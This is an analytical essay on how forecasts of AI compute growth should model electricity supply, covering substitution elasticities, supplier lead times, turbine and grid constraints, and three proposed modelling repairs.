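For a developer with a given set of chips, the elasticity of substitution between power and other inputs is probably close to zero over a few weeks, since the only way to save power is to slow some chips down or turn them off. It is higher over several years, because the developer can buy more efficient chips. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that find elasticities between industries' inputs that are well below 1 and sometimes close to zero, but firms within one industry can usually replace each other. Similarly,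 a developer who loses one site can look for another, unless every site is short of power.

The share also changes in a shortage. In the example with an elasticity of 0.2, halving the power supply raises power's share of the total value from 10% to 64%. Oil's share also rose, from about 2% in 1970 to about 7.5% around 1980, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, almost three times the 0.23% that the theorem gives. Judging oil's importance by its 1970 share would have understated the loss.

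Davidson's model already uses this type of function for tasks, and Davidson could have treated the inputs to computing in the same way.

### A jump in demand, foreseen and unforeseen

Suppose power for AI arrives three years after suppliers order it, and they order enough to meet the demand they expect by then. Demand has been growing 20% a year and is 10 GW in year 0, when growth rises to 50% a year. Suppliers who did not expect the faster growth recognize it in year 1, and their larger orders arrive in year 4.

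| Year | Demand | Capacity if suppliers foresaw the jump | Capacity if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 1 | 15 GW | 15 GW | 12 GW |
| 2 | 22.5 GW | 22.5 GW | 14.4 GW |
| 3 | 33.8 GW | 33.8 GW | 17.3 GW |
| 4 | 50.6 GW | 50.6 GW | 50.6 GW, if suppliers can add 33 GW in a year |

If suppliers foresee the jump, the lead time makes no difference to how fast computing grows. They just have to order earlier. If they don't, developers have barely half the power they want by year 3 and are about 1.7 years behind. The general rule is:

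capacity ÷ demand = (expected growth factor ÷ actual growth factor)^(lead time in years)

Here that is (1.2 ÷ 1.5)^3, or 51%. With a one-year lead time it would be 80%. Catching up is also harder than the table makes it look, because adding 33 GW in year 4 takes about twice as much construction as suppliers with good foresight would need that year.

The demand for AI power was largely a surprise. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, write that the large data centers of 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reports that EPRI's latest demand estimates were about 60% higher than it had anticipated two years earlier. Small errors in planned growth also add up. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that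 if the largest technology companies plan for 30% growth a year and then want 40%, they will be about 20 GW short in 2030.

Suppliers may also see demand coming and still not add enough capacity. Makers of gas turbines expanded in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to grow rapidly, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted some of them. A new turbine factory takes decades to earn back its cost, so its owner needs to believe the AI boom will last.

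In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time. In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay the cluster until about 2035.

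Five years seems too long. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so by Epoch AI's rule the lead time would be only 1.8 years longer than it is now. The rest of the delay comes from assuming that investors pause at each stage to see whether the last expansion paid off. Epoch AI thought lead times could increase by about half as much as it expected. By late 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared there yet.

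### The case for leaving power out

A model that includes everything is useless, and Cotra had good reason to focus on the compute requirement, which was far more uncertain than the power supply. This largely justifies leaving power out of a forecast for a date decades away. It justifies the omission less well for takeoff, which is forecast to last only a few years, so a one-year delay changes the result substantially. Leaving out a limit also always biases the result toward faster growth. Even a forecaster who keeps the equation simple can convert its result into gigawatts at the end in a few lines.

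The best defense of the omission is that developers can afford to pay for more supply. In Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues note that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in current frontier data centers, so developers could pay three times the usual price for power. They expect GE Vernova and Siemens to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030. Solar construction at the 2024 rate would add another 200 GW over five years, which they count as about 40 GW of data-center supply. Cutting data centers' electricity use by 1% over the year, at the right hours, could free 126 GW of existing capacity. They conclude that power shortages will delay construction by months rather than years.

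Dwarkesh Podcast argues that AI companies could pay enough for turbines to fund more factory capacity. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion from 100 GW of turbines over five years, and they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost, so paying double for it might be worthwhile to get it sooner.

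The construction record up to late 2026 mostly supports them. But the 200 GW of turbines is for the whole world. American customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine deliveries follow the same pattern, the United States would get 60 to 75 GW for all uses. Mitsubishi and smaller manufacturers would add to that. AI companies could still reach the 100 GW that Epoch AI assumes they need, but they would probably have to buy other customers' places in the delivery queue or rely heavily on solar power and flexible demand.

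The regulated part of the market has responded much less. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, report that PJM's July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for 2028–29, although expected demand for that year had risen by about 2 GW. They suggest that even without slow permits, a company that owns several power plants may earn more by not building another while demand grows, because a new plant would lower the price for all of them. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that in a high-demand scenario, bottlenecks keep much of the new generation from opening by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants run more instead. High prices seem to increase supply faster when a developer can pay an equipment maker directly than when the money has to go through capacity auctions and utility planning.

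A spending cap could also be defended as a way to represent all these frictions together, but it can do so only for one year. At H100 prices, $100 billion buys chips that need about 5.7 GW. On Epoch AI's 2024 trends, the same budget in 2030 buys chips that need more than 11 GW, so a cap set to match a power limit at H100 prices would be far too loose by 2030. More efficient chips also relax a power limit, but they don't relax a spending cap unless they are cheaper.

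Modeling frictions in general terms has a similar problem. *GATE* makes rapid expansion more expensive, but it still finds that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today. Epoch AI, which built the model, calls that prediction dubious in its essay on lead times and notes that GATE does not very explicitly represent steps that must happen in sequence.

The last objection, a serious one, is that a fixed power cap may be worse than none. The cap in Epoch AI's 2024 study was too low by perhaps a factor of two within two years. Georgia Power once said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier. A forecaster in 2020 who capped data-center power at the flat level of the previous decade would have done much worse than Cotra. This is a good argument against using a single number from utilities' plans. A wide range that rises over time would have been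 safer, and even a poor range would have shown readers that the forecast depended on someone building power plants.

### Other limits behind the same price

Chip factories have an even smaller cost share than electricity. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that Nvidia's $200 billion of revenue in 2025 required about $6 billion of wear on the factories of TSMC, which makes its chips. These factories account for only 3% of the price, but they matter more than the cost-share argument implies, because Nvidia can't sell a chip without them and Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build.

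Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI reports that TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, but new packaging plants need complex equipment from many vendors. Because of memory limits, a forecast in FLOP can also overstate how much work a set of chips will do, even if the number of chips is right. When Dean estimates how many AI research agents a company can run, he uses the speed at which chips read memory instead of the number of operations they perform.

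Construction workers are easier to replace, at least over a few years. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene employs more than 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 of the country's 8 million construction workers. Higher wages could probably attract that many, so the single price works reasonably well here.

Spending more does little to speed up permits. An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in Texas, according to Pandey and colleagues, and a developer can't legally pay the regulator to hurry. Governments can also stop construction. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) mentions that Amsterdam paused new data centers because its grid had no room for them.

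Public consent is the hardest input to price, because paying more for power may reduce it. Crosier and colleagues model the Texas grid with data-center demand rising by 6 GW a year. If nobody builds new plants, the wholesale price roughly doubles in ten years. Under their demand curves, data centers then get about 40 of the 68 GW they would use at the old price, while all other customers get 23 of 74 GW. Voters would hardly accept that division of power. The example is extreme, but electricity bills were already a central issue in New Jersey's 2025 election for governor. A speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* doubts that Americans will pay perhaps a trillion dollars to modernize the grid for a technology that most of them distrust.

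### Three ways to repair the models

A modeler could add power as a hard cap, a price that rises with demand, or capacity that arrives some years after someone orders it.

| Repair | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Power available each year, AI's share, the largest run's share, chip efficiency, run length | Does not respond when developers pay more |
| Rising supply curve | How much supply grows after one, three and ten years of higher prices | Places in the grid queue have no price to observe |
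| Capacity with delays | Order books, lead times, cancellation rates, suppliers' expectations | Requires a forecast of what suppliers will believe |

The hard cap is the simplest option, and Epoch AI's 2024 study shows how to build one. For a training run spread over many sites, the study takes the smaller of the limits set by power supply and network links, because the run needs both. It then takes the larger of that result and the largest run a single campus could support, because the developer can choose either and a cap that ignored this choice would be too strict.

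A rising supply curve lets developers buy their way out of a shortage at a cost:

power price = normal price × (power wanted ÷ normal supply)^(1/ε)

The elasticity of supply, ε, measures how readily suppliers respond to higher prices. Suppose power is normally 10% of the cost of computing, and developers want twice the normal supply. If ε is 1, the power price doubles and computing costs 10% more. If ε is 0.5, the price quadruples and computing costs 30% more. If ε is 0.2, the price rises 32-fold and computing costs about four times as much, which is close to a hard cap. Cotra's equation corresponds to an infinite ε.

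The elasticity ε is hard to choose. Equipment prices offer some evidence. Pandey and colleagues put small gas turbines that developers can install quickly at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, about twice Epoch AI's 2024 figure for an ordinary gas plant. But the two kinds of plant differ in more than installation speed, and the elasticity is surely much lower over one year than over ten. Newkirk and colleagues' method could give better estimates because it puts fast, expensive power and slow, cheap power on the same scale.

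The third repair keeps track of orders:

power this year = power last year + completed orders from earlier years − retirements

This kind of model can distinguish a two-year shortage from a ten-year one and include cancellations. Crosier and colleagues also let plants and data centers arrive at random times, with a few very large data centers among many small ones, so their model gives a range of possible shortages instead of one path. The data are harder to get because manufacturers publish some order totals but often don't say how much is for AI, and developers reserve equipment for projects they may never build.

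The best model depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For a date in the 2050s, suppliers have time to respond, so a single price is probably good enough if the modeler checks how many gigawatts the final forecast requires. For a three-year takeoff, most of the power developers can use is already on order at the start, so it is better to model capacity with delays. A modeler could also combine the two approaches, using known orders for the first few years and a supply curve after that.
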